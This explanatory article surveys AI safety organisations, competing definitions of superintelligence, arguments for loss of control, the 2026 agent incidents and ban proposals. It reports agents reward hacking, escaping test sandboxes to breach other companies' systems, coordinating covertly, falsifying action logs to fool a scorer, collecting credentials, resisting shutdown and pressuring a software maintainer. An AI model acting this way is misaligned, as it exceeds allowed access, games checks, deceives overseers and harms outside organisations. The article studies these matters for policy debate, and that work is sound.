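# What AI safety organisations say about superintelligence and how they want AI regulated

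## Who the organisations are and what they mean by superintelligence

AI safety organisations are nonprofit groups that study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and press governments and companies to reduce them. Their central claim is that AI systems may become capable enough to escape human control, and that humanity could then lose the ability to decide its own future or die out. Most of them have in mind superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say they aim to build it.

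The organisations agree more about the danger than about how to address it. Their proposals range from a worldwide legal ban on superintelligence to requiring developers to publish their safety plans. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that US President Donald Trump had resisted calls for more oversight, which put him at odds even with heads of AI companies such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

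### The campaigning organisations

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is probably the richest of these organisations. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded it in March 2014. It is based in Campbell, California, and has offices in Washington, Brussels and London. Elon Musk gave $10 million for its first research grants in 2015. Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, later gave far more, and FLI's endowment was $665.8 million in 2021. The institute makes grants, lobbies and organises open letters. It successfully pressed the European Union to bring general-purpose systems such as GPT-4 under its AI Act. In March 2026 it organised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose backers include the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. More than a million people had signed it by September.

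The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a charity in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to build advanced AI. He came to think that such a system would be dangerous by default, and the institute spent most of the next two decades on the mathematics of making AI safe. Its leaders no longer expect that research to succeed in time, and they now work on persuading the public and drafting the terms of an international agreement.

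ControlAI, a London nonprofit that Andrea Miotti founded in 2023, focuses on legislators. On its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, the group says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the US, the UK, Canada and Germany since November 2024. By its own count, its supporters include over 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers, among them Viscount Camrose, a former UK minister for AI.

PauseAI is a protest movement that Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started in Utrecht in May 2023. Its members demonstrated outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels that month, and a year later they held protests in thirteen countries before an AI summit in Seoul. The movement wants a temporary halt to training the most powerful general AI systems, and an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

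Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco in 2022. Much of its work is research. Its staff, for instance, worked with Carnegie Mellon University to develop an automated way to find inputs that get past a chatbot's safety measures. CAIS also runs a computing cluster for outside researchers. US tax law limits how much a charity may lobby, so CAIS has a separate lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund. The Action Fund sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on large AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

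The remaining groups work mostly on bills that a legislature might pass soon. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lobbies in Washington under Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. Its legal form, a "social welfare" nonprofit, lets it lobby without the limits that bind a charity. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was fifteen, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. It has kept its base of young activists while moving on to frontier AI. Secure AI Project, a smaller nonprofit under Nick Beckstead, helps write state bills. Encode and Secure AI Project both co-sponsored SB 53, California's 2025 law on safety disclosure, which in California means that they backed and helped to shape the bill from outside the legislature. (The Alliance for Secure AI, which Brendan Steinhauser runs, is a different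 group.)

Some of the organisations' money comes from the same few donors. Tallinn co-founded FLI and has also given money to MIRI. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has made large grants to both MIRI and CAIS. It is the grant-maker of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Organisations that share donors can still disagree about policy, and MIRI thinks most of the bills the lobbying groups work on are far too weak.

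### Evaluators and research bodies

The campaigners draw much of their evidence from organisations that test AI models or examine companies' safety practices. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in Berkeley. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, led its split from an older research nonprofit in 2023. Its staff give AI models software and research tasks and compare the results with the time skilled people need for the same work. They also look for signs that a model could act against its developers' wishes. METR is funded by donations rather than fees from the companies it tests. SaferAI, a French nonprofit founded by Siméon Campos, grades how well companies manage risk and contributes to technical standards for the EU's AI Act. Governments also test models, including the US through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

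Evaluators produce measurements, which should be worth publishing whatever the result, while campaigners start from a demand and look for measurements that bear on it. Evaluators need companies to give them access, and a company that dislikes a finding can make the next test harder to arrange. Campaigners have no such access to lose, but they choose which results to repeat. Some organisations do both kinds of work. CAIS builds tests and also lobbies through its Action Fund, and FLI publishes report cards on the companies it wants Congress to restrain.

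### History: the letter and the statement of 2023

The public campaign dates from the spring of 2023. In March, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, publicly and verifiably, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Musk, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No pause followed. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, while Yudkowsky thought six months far too short and argued for an indefinite halt. On 30 May CAIS published a one-sentence statement, a format that the researcher David Krueger had proposed. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global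 priority. It asked for no particular law, which probably helps to explain why Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it along with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and over a hundred professors of AI. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected to such warnings from people who had invested billions in the same companies, and other critics wanted attention on harms that AI was already causing. Later documents have drawn on both texts. The Senate Legislative Counsel (2026) quoted the pause letter's demand in a draft bill for a moratorium on new AI data centres, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* presented FLI's October 2025 call for a ban as building on the center's own statement.

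### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model drops out of this category when better ones appear. Laws need a more fixed definition, so legislators have often used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In 2023, FLI suggested it as a rough proxy for a system's power. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also use it in the bill to ban superintelligence that they introduced in September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would pause work on "advanced AI", which means systems whose training took 10^25 or more operations. A chip that performs a million billion operations a second would take about 317 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would take about twelve days.

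Compute has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts. But training methods improve, so a later model may reach the same ability with fewer operations and fall below the threshold. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 uses capability instead. According to The Washington Times (2026), its "covered frontier models" are those that meet a threshold of advanced cyber capability, whatever their training cost. Capability is closer to what people worry about, but nobody can be sure whether a model meets the threshold until someone has built and tested it.

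Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Developers train a modern model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its answers score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. This makes alignment difficult because a model can score well for reasons the developers did not intend. For example, a chatbot that human raters score highly may have learned to flatter them rather than help them.

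Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. It could happen abruptly, if a system copied itself out of reach or blocked attempts to switch it off, or slowly, as governments and firms hand over so many decisions that they can't take them back. Loss of control is a separate problem from poor alignment. A badly aligned system that its operators can still switch off is a faulty product. The organisations most fear badly aligned systems that no one can stop.

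Recursive self-improvement is AI systems doing AI research with less and less human work. A model that writes code and runs experiments helps build its successor, and a more capable successor can take over more of the work. Whether this loop accelerates is an open question. It depends on whether the remaining problems get harder faster than the researchers get better, and on how much progress depends on chips and experiments as well as intelligence. If it does accelerate, people will have less time to check each generation of models before the next arrives.

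### Three meanings of superintelligence

Superintelligence generally means a theoretical AI that surpasses both today's models and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a system that would equal human reasoning (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). A ban needs a more exact definition, and there are several in the current debate. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave one in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, and Sanders and Casar wrote another into their bill. The White House added a third on 29 September 2026, in an executive order described in Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

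| Where the word appears | What it means there | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FLI's statement, October 2025 | AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | Future systems only |
| Sanders-Casar bill, September 2026 | AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Future systems, perhaps near ones |
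| White House order, September 2026 | Whatever US law already defines as AI | Existing software of every kind |

FLI's definition of superintelligence is very demanding. A system that beat the best specialists in nine fields out of ten but failed in the tenth would arguably not meet it. The definition also appears only in a paragraph of context above the demand itself, which calls for a prohibition without saying how anyone would recognise a prohibited system. That omission is acceptable in a petition but not in a criminal statute, and violations of the Sanders-Casar bill could carry up to 20 years in prison.

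Under the bill, a system is illegal if it meets either of two tests. The first is cognitive performance superior to that of humans in "most" domains, a much lower bar than FLI's "essentially all". The bill doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. The second test is dangerous ability, regardless of how broad the system's skills are. A system with mediocre general skills would meet it if it could plan and carry out an attack that killed or subjugated humanity. This test fits the organisations' fears more closely than any comparison with human intelligence does, but it's hard to see how a regulator could establish such an ability before a disaster, except by inferring it from lesser signs. The bill names some of these signs as "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call says include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological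 weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

Small changes in wording affect which systems a ban would cover. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed banning systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, including any that someone could easily modify to do so. That would have covered AGI as well as superintelligence. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the plan, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought Astra might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the summary's wording could have banned a product already on sale. Three weeks later, press accounts of the bill mentioned only systems that exceed human ability, not those that match it.

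ControlAI defines superintelligent AI by its power rather than its cognitive ability, as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". A system could outperform every human at cognitive tasks and still lack the money, machines or allies to overpower a state. ControlAI therefore assumes in its definition part of what its campaign sets out to prove, that superior intelligence would lead to superior power.

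The White House order tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. The change of name has nothing to do with any of the thresholds above. A week before the order, Trump had tried out the name at the United Nations, saying that the word artificial "makes it sound fake". He then polled his followers on Truth Social. Stanciuc reported that 65% of more than 50,000 votes favoured "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

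The legal meaning stays the same. *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. Spam filters and programs that suggest films plausibly qualify. In a federal document after September 2026, "Super Intelligence" may therefore refer to software that no safety organisation has proposed to ban, and an official who promises American leadership in SI has not necessarily endorsed building a machine that outperforms humanity.

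The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition of SI for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. That period ended on 28 November. If Congress adopted the new term, only the definitions in law would distinguish the "artificial superintelligence" covered by a ban from "super intelligence", which includes spam filters.

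## The dangers the organisations describe and the evidence for them

The organisations most fear that people will lose control of a superintelligence and that humanity will not survive. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue this most forcefully in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes their central claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

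Other organisations are less certain, at least in public. CAIS wrote of "the risk of extinction" in its 2023 statement but gave no probability. FLI put "even potential human extinction" at the end of a list of concerns that begins with people losing their economic role. ControlAI asks lawmakers to agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". PauseAI publishes a list of individual researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which run from below 0.01% to above 99%. MIRI and the more moderate groups both believe what they are saying, but some of the difference between them is about tactics. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the moderate groups think caution preserves their access to government and industry, while MIRI thinks the public will respond to a plain statement.

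The argument for loss of control has four premises:

1. Developers will build AI systems that are more capable than people.
2. Training does not reliably give a system the aims its developers intend.
3. A capable system with other aims has a reason to resist correction.
4. AI systems that do AI research could leave people little time to correct mistakes.

### Building systems more capable than people

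Nothing in the laws of physics requires machine minds to stay inferior to human ones, and Lawfare points out that aeroplanes and nuclear weapons also once seemed unattainable. This shows only that superintelligence is possible. The evidence that it might come soon is the rate at which AI is improving. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, reported that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months (The Express Tribune, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, 2026). At that rate, it grows three- to eightfold in a year.

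This premise would be false if there were a permanent limit on what machines can learn. Slower progress would only postpone the problem, although a delay of decades would greatly help anyone trying to solve it. Yudkowsky and Soares's main claim doesn't depend on a date, because it is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence.

### Training and aims

Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Training rewards behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same good behaviour during training. Those aims may lead to different behaviour later, when the system has options it never had before. They compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food, because those who ate it had more surviving children. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Nobody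 could easily have predicted sucralose from what natural selection rewarded.

OpenAI gave a small example of the same problem in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). During training, it asked an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software over many steps) to recreate a software package. The agent found a flaw in the testing setup, obtained the original package, copied it and received a high reward. In its written reasoning, the agent considered whether this was allowed, then dismissed the question: "We just need solve. Fine." OpenAI found that this kind of cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, became more common during one training run, and that training then reinforced it.

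The argument depends most on the premise that developers cannot reliably give a system the aims they want. If they could, the system would have no reason to work against them, however capable it was. People often confuse a weak and a strong version of this premise. The weak version, that training sometimes produces aims or habits nobody intended, is now hard to dispute. MIRI needs the strong version, that present methods will almost certainly give a superintelligence aims that are fatal to people. A dependable way to inspect a model's aims before release would defeat the strong version, and so would evidence that roughly correct aims are good enough. Today's models do mostly do what people ask, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good behaviour in a system that still depends on its supervisors is little evidence of how one that doesn't would behave.

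### Resisting correction

A system pursuing almost any aim has a reason to prevent people from switching it off or changing that aim, because it would then achieve less of it. It also has a reason to acquire money, computing power and information, which would usually help it achieve more. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. The system does not have to hate people or want to rule them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to die largely as a side effect, as the system puts the planet's energy and materials to other uses.

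Rudaw reported in July that the UN panel had found some AI systems that resisted attempts to shut them down. The panel also wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". The absence of a guarantee is weak evidence of danger, since few technologies have one. The resistance to shutdown is stronger evidence, though a model can resist because it is overcommitted to finishing a task, with no wider plan.

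This premise would not hold for a system whose only goal was its current task, or one that put accepting human correction above its other goals. It is harder to say whether a system that did resist would win. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a game between a novice and a strong chess program, where the novice can't predict the program's moves but can predict that it will win. But chess players start with the same pieces, whereas a new AI system would start with only what its operators had given it and would have to acquire any other resources it needed without alarming them.

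### AI research done by AI

Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and repairing it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this will not work for superintelligence, because the first serious failure may leave nobody to repair it. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers must get right before it leaves the ground. Recursive self-improvement would make this worse, because if AI systems did most of the research, only a few months might pass between the last model that people could safely correct and the first that they couldn't.

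Reward hacking would add to the difficulty. The agent that copied the software package got a high reward without recreating anything. A laboratory that relied on AI systems to do its research would have to check that the improvements they reported were real, and it would have less time to do so.

If progress were slow, this premise would be false, but the rest of the argument could still hold. People would have more time, and the outcome would depend on how they used it.

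Arithmetic helps explain why organisations with such different levels of certainty can back similar laws. For a superintelligence, once built, to kill everyone, its aims must be wrong, it must resist correction, and it must succeed. A person who thinks each step is 90% likely, given the ones before, arrives at a 73% chance of extinction, while someone who thinks each is 50% likely arrives at about 12%. The second person is far from MIRI's near-certainty but may still want a ban.

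### Misuse, concentration of power and replacement

The organisations also warn of dangers that would remain even if developers solved alignment, because an obedient system would serve whoever commands it, including a terrorist or a dictator.

Biological attack is the form of misuse that worries the organisations most, because a pathogen can spread far beyond its first victims. In 2025 researchers from CAIS, the nonprofit SecureBio and other institutions published a test of practical laboratory problems in virology. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. Making a virus also takes materials and manual skill, but the scarcity of expert troubleshooting used to provide some protection. Cyberattacks need no laboratory, so an AI system can carry out more of the work by itself. Even prominent sceptics about extinction now treat the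 threat of cyberattack as urgent.

Concentration of power is a danger because AI could do work that rulers have always needed people to do. A government that wants to crush its opponents depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse. If machines could replace them, that check would disappear. UN News (2026) reported that the UN panel also raised the problem of very few governments and companies controlling powerful AI.

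People could also lose control gradually, without anyone planning it, as AI replaces human work and judgement. Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states and companies serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes and cooperation. Each decision to hand a task to AI may be sensible on its own, since a firm that refuses will lose to one that accepts. After enough such decisions, institutions might have little reason to act on what people want. Legislators would find this hard to address because there is no single dangerous model to prohibit.

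### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents reached other organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Three bodies disclosed such cases within about two weeks. (Words like "tried" and "believed" are shorthand here for what the agents did and what they wrote in their reasoning.)

The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been running a hacking test in an environment without direct internet access, with its usual safeguards reduced. The models got out by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. They then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials to Hugging Face's messaging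 platform. OpenAI said that its customers' data was unaffected.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They worked out how to produce the right answers within hours, but believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could cheat on the test. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's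 version of the scorer did not check how they had got their answers.

Some agents recognised that they were going beyond what they were allowed to do. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The agents also researched how to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, all of them small. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the investigation that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

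OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded the company's safeguards, and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

Anthropic responded to OpenAI's disclosure by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. It described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious, the models reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the host removed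 it about an hour later.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. The company therefore called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. That fairly describes much of what happened, but it is also the description that suits Anthropic best. In all four runs of one test, an older model recognised that its target was real and kept going. The newest of the three models stopped when it realised the same thing. Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging but warned that three uncontrolled cases are weak evidence.

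On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions during test runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it thought harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

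AISI's agents did not escape their tests, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off filters against misuse. The press report *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) blurred this difference between the cases by grouping AISI's with two further OpenAI cases disclosed the same day. AISI could not tell how far its agents believed they were in a fictional exercise. Some test instructions also contained errors that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. These errors can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

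The UN panel devoted its first thematic brief to the Hugging Face incident. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, named three conditions for loss of control and said that all three had come together that summer: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Bengio had already raised the alarm in 2023 by signing FLI's pause letter, but the brief also had the backing of 40 experts from every region. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. It was more concerned that current training may lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions.

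OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, so the danger arose without a public release. OpenAI took that model out of use and delayed training runs for its frontier models. It said the incident reinforced the need to keep safeguards ahead of the risks, including by controlling the pace of capability development when necessary.

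### From the incidents to extinction

The incidents support the weak version of the claim about training. In OpenAI's case, agents pursued something their developers did not want, with enough skill to get through two companies' defences. The incidents also provide some evidence about resistance to correction. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the affected software in early July, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and by 8 July agents had found another way to communicate. OpenAI reported that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and begun collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group, which is the kind of behaviour instrumental convergence predicts.

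Other findings fit the theory less well. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gain information for the rest, which systems intent on survival would be unlikely to do. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched joined the message board. The goal remained a test score throughout, and people stopped the activity once they understood it.

Extinction would require a system to defeat people who knew about it and were trying to stop it, probably in many countries at once. None of the incidents tested whether a system could do this. They also involved tests in which operators had weakened safeguards and asked the systems to hack, so the rate of misbehaviour in them can't be assumed to hold in ordinary use. The summary of the panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.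 The panel added that uncertainty is not evidence that future systems will stay controllable. Anyone who thought extinction very unlikely before the summer should probably now think it somewhat more likely, mainly because companies were so slow to notice what their agents were doing. An OpenAI team had seen signs of the problem in late May, nearly two months before the company stopped it.

### The sceptics

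The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades because people and institutions adapt slowly. On this view there is time to deal with problems as they appear, and people can remain in charge.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, see the summer's incidents primarily as security problems. They argue that known methods of control, which limit what a system can do whatever its aims, would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and they think extra money would do more good in control than in alignment research. They also reject the assumption that an agent outside its operators' control is inherently catastrophic, and would rather build defences against specific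 threats, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They argue that the incidents support their view that AI develops continuously, because agents misbehaved conspicuously while they were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues.

Kapoor and Narayanan also admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. The admission about precautions matters most, because a theory in which people stay in control depends on people making the effort to do so.

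Many safety researchers welcome work on control, and Redwood Research did much to establish the field. MIRI replies that control works only while its designers can outthink the system they are trying to control. The UN panel, which does not campaign, also left open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them. *AI Deception*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, warns that tools for detecting deceptive AI are already falling behind. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects do not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, but it accepts that Kapoor and Narayanan's policy conclusions may be right.

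The incidents also give some reason to doubt that misbehaviour will be easy to notice. Anthropic had to search its records to find cases dating back to April, and the two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Kapoor and Narayanan's advice about what to do now is sound even if MIRI is right about superintelligence, but their optimism about later systems depends on companies and governments following that advice.

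Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, rejects an earlier step in the argument. He has long argued that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, lack the understanding of the physical world that human-level intelligence needs, and that making them bigger will not give them that understanding. He also thinks people wrongly assume that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. In his view, humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals, and engineers need not build it into machines. He expects AI to become safer through design and refinement, as jet engines did.

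If LeCun is right about language models, the danger is further off but does not go away, because he is trying to build machines that understand the world better. The organisations answer his point about domination with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will seek many of the same useful things. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no apparent desire to rule anyone, and they collected credentials because credentials were useful. LeCun and MIRI differ most over the comparison with jet engines. Engineers made jets safe by learning from crashes, but MIRI's central argument is that there would be no second attempt with superintelligence. LeCun's answer requires that AI systems fail in small ways first and that the lessons still apply to much more capable ones. Small failures did happen in 2026, but nobody knows whether the lessons will carry over.

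AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, argues that talk of superintelligence distracts from harms that AI is already causing and makes AI companies' products seem more powerful than they are. In 2020, for example, it found that a Google image-recognition service labelled a thermometer as a gun when a dark-skinned hand was holding it. Unlike the hypothetical victims of a superintelligence, people who suffer from errors like this can be identified and compensated now.

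Hendrycks replied to this kind of criticism in 2023 by saying that societies can manage several risks at once, and some evidence supports him. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Present harms remained their greater concern. However, the experiments measured public opinion. Legislative time is more limited than public attention, so a committee that spends its session on superintelligence may well not get to credit scoring.

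## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence, and whether the public supports them

Because of these dangers, some of the organisations want governments to make it illegal to develop superintelligence. A petition called for a ban in October 2025, and by September 2026 there was a bill in the US Congress to impose one, with long prison terms for violators. The petition's ban would end once certain conditions were met, whereas the bill's would be permanent.

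### FLI's statement

FLI published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". If researchers agreed that a design was safe but most people still didn't want it, the ban would stay.

The ban would apply to development, whether or not a company plans to release the result. A rule that covered only products would have missed the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release that model. The drawback is that governments can see products much more easily than research inside a company.

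*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists some of the first people to sign. They included Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Wozniak, who had all signed earlier warnings about AI or the 2023 pause letter. The political range was new, with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signing alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signers included Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The public could sign too, and more than 100,000 people had done so by the end of 2025.

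The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed CAIS's 2023 statement, but they did not sign this one. FLI was asking them to give up superintelligence, which their companies were trying to build.

Several signers argue that people can have most of the benefits of AI without superintelligence, by developing tools for particular jobs in medicine, science and energy. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far". How much people would lose under a ban depends on whether specialised tools can deliver those benefits. Some of the most impressive scientific results of 2026 came from general-purpose models, and nobody knows how much further progress would need systems that a ban might cover.

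FLI does not specify who would judge whether either condition holds. Scientific consensus could mean a finding by an official panel, a survey of researchers or the absence of serious dissent. Unanimity can't be the standard, because LeCun and Yudkowsky disagree so widely. Public buy-in could mean a referendum, a vote in a legislature or a series of favourable polls, and the public might be one country's or the whole world's. A petition can leave these questions open, and probably gains signatures by doing so, but anyone drafting a law would have to settle them.

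The Senate Legislative Counsel soon quoted the statement's demand in the findings of the March 2026 draft bill on data centres, just after the passage from the 2023 pause letter.

### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI wants individual countries to pass bans without waiting for a treaty. Miotti and several colleagues set out the reasoning in *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years while governments build the institutions and scientists do the research needed to control it. The plan would also ban abilities that could lead to superintelligence, such as improving other AI systems or breaking out of the computing environment set by a system's operators, so it does not depend on anyone recognising a finished superintelligence. Developers of other powerful models would need a licence.

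A parliament can pass a national ban without another country's consent. A country that has accepted the drawbacks of a ban also has a strong reason to press others to do the same. But a ban in Britain alone would do little to slow the rest of the world, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Google DeepMind, based in London, is the main exception, but its parent company could move the work abroad.

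In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". OpenAI had also called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", but Miotti went much further, arguing that superintelligence research should be illegal.

ControlAI counts more than 125 British supporters, which is impressive for a group founded in 2023, but supporting its campaign does not require supporting a ban. The British supporters signed a statement warning about superintelligence and calling on the government to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto. A lawmaker who prefers licensing to a ban could sign it. Some supporters want to go further. Zac Goldsmith, a former environment minister, has called for an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence.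 Even if all the supporters sit at Westminster, they make up fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses of Parliament.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

The sponsors say they are holding AI companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Meta as saying it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors complain that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep these commitments. OpenAI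 says it delayed training runs after the Hugging Face incident. The disagreement is about whether a company should decide when its own promise applies. Casar told Roll Call that relying on voluntary commitments, based on each company's tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry".

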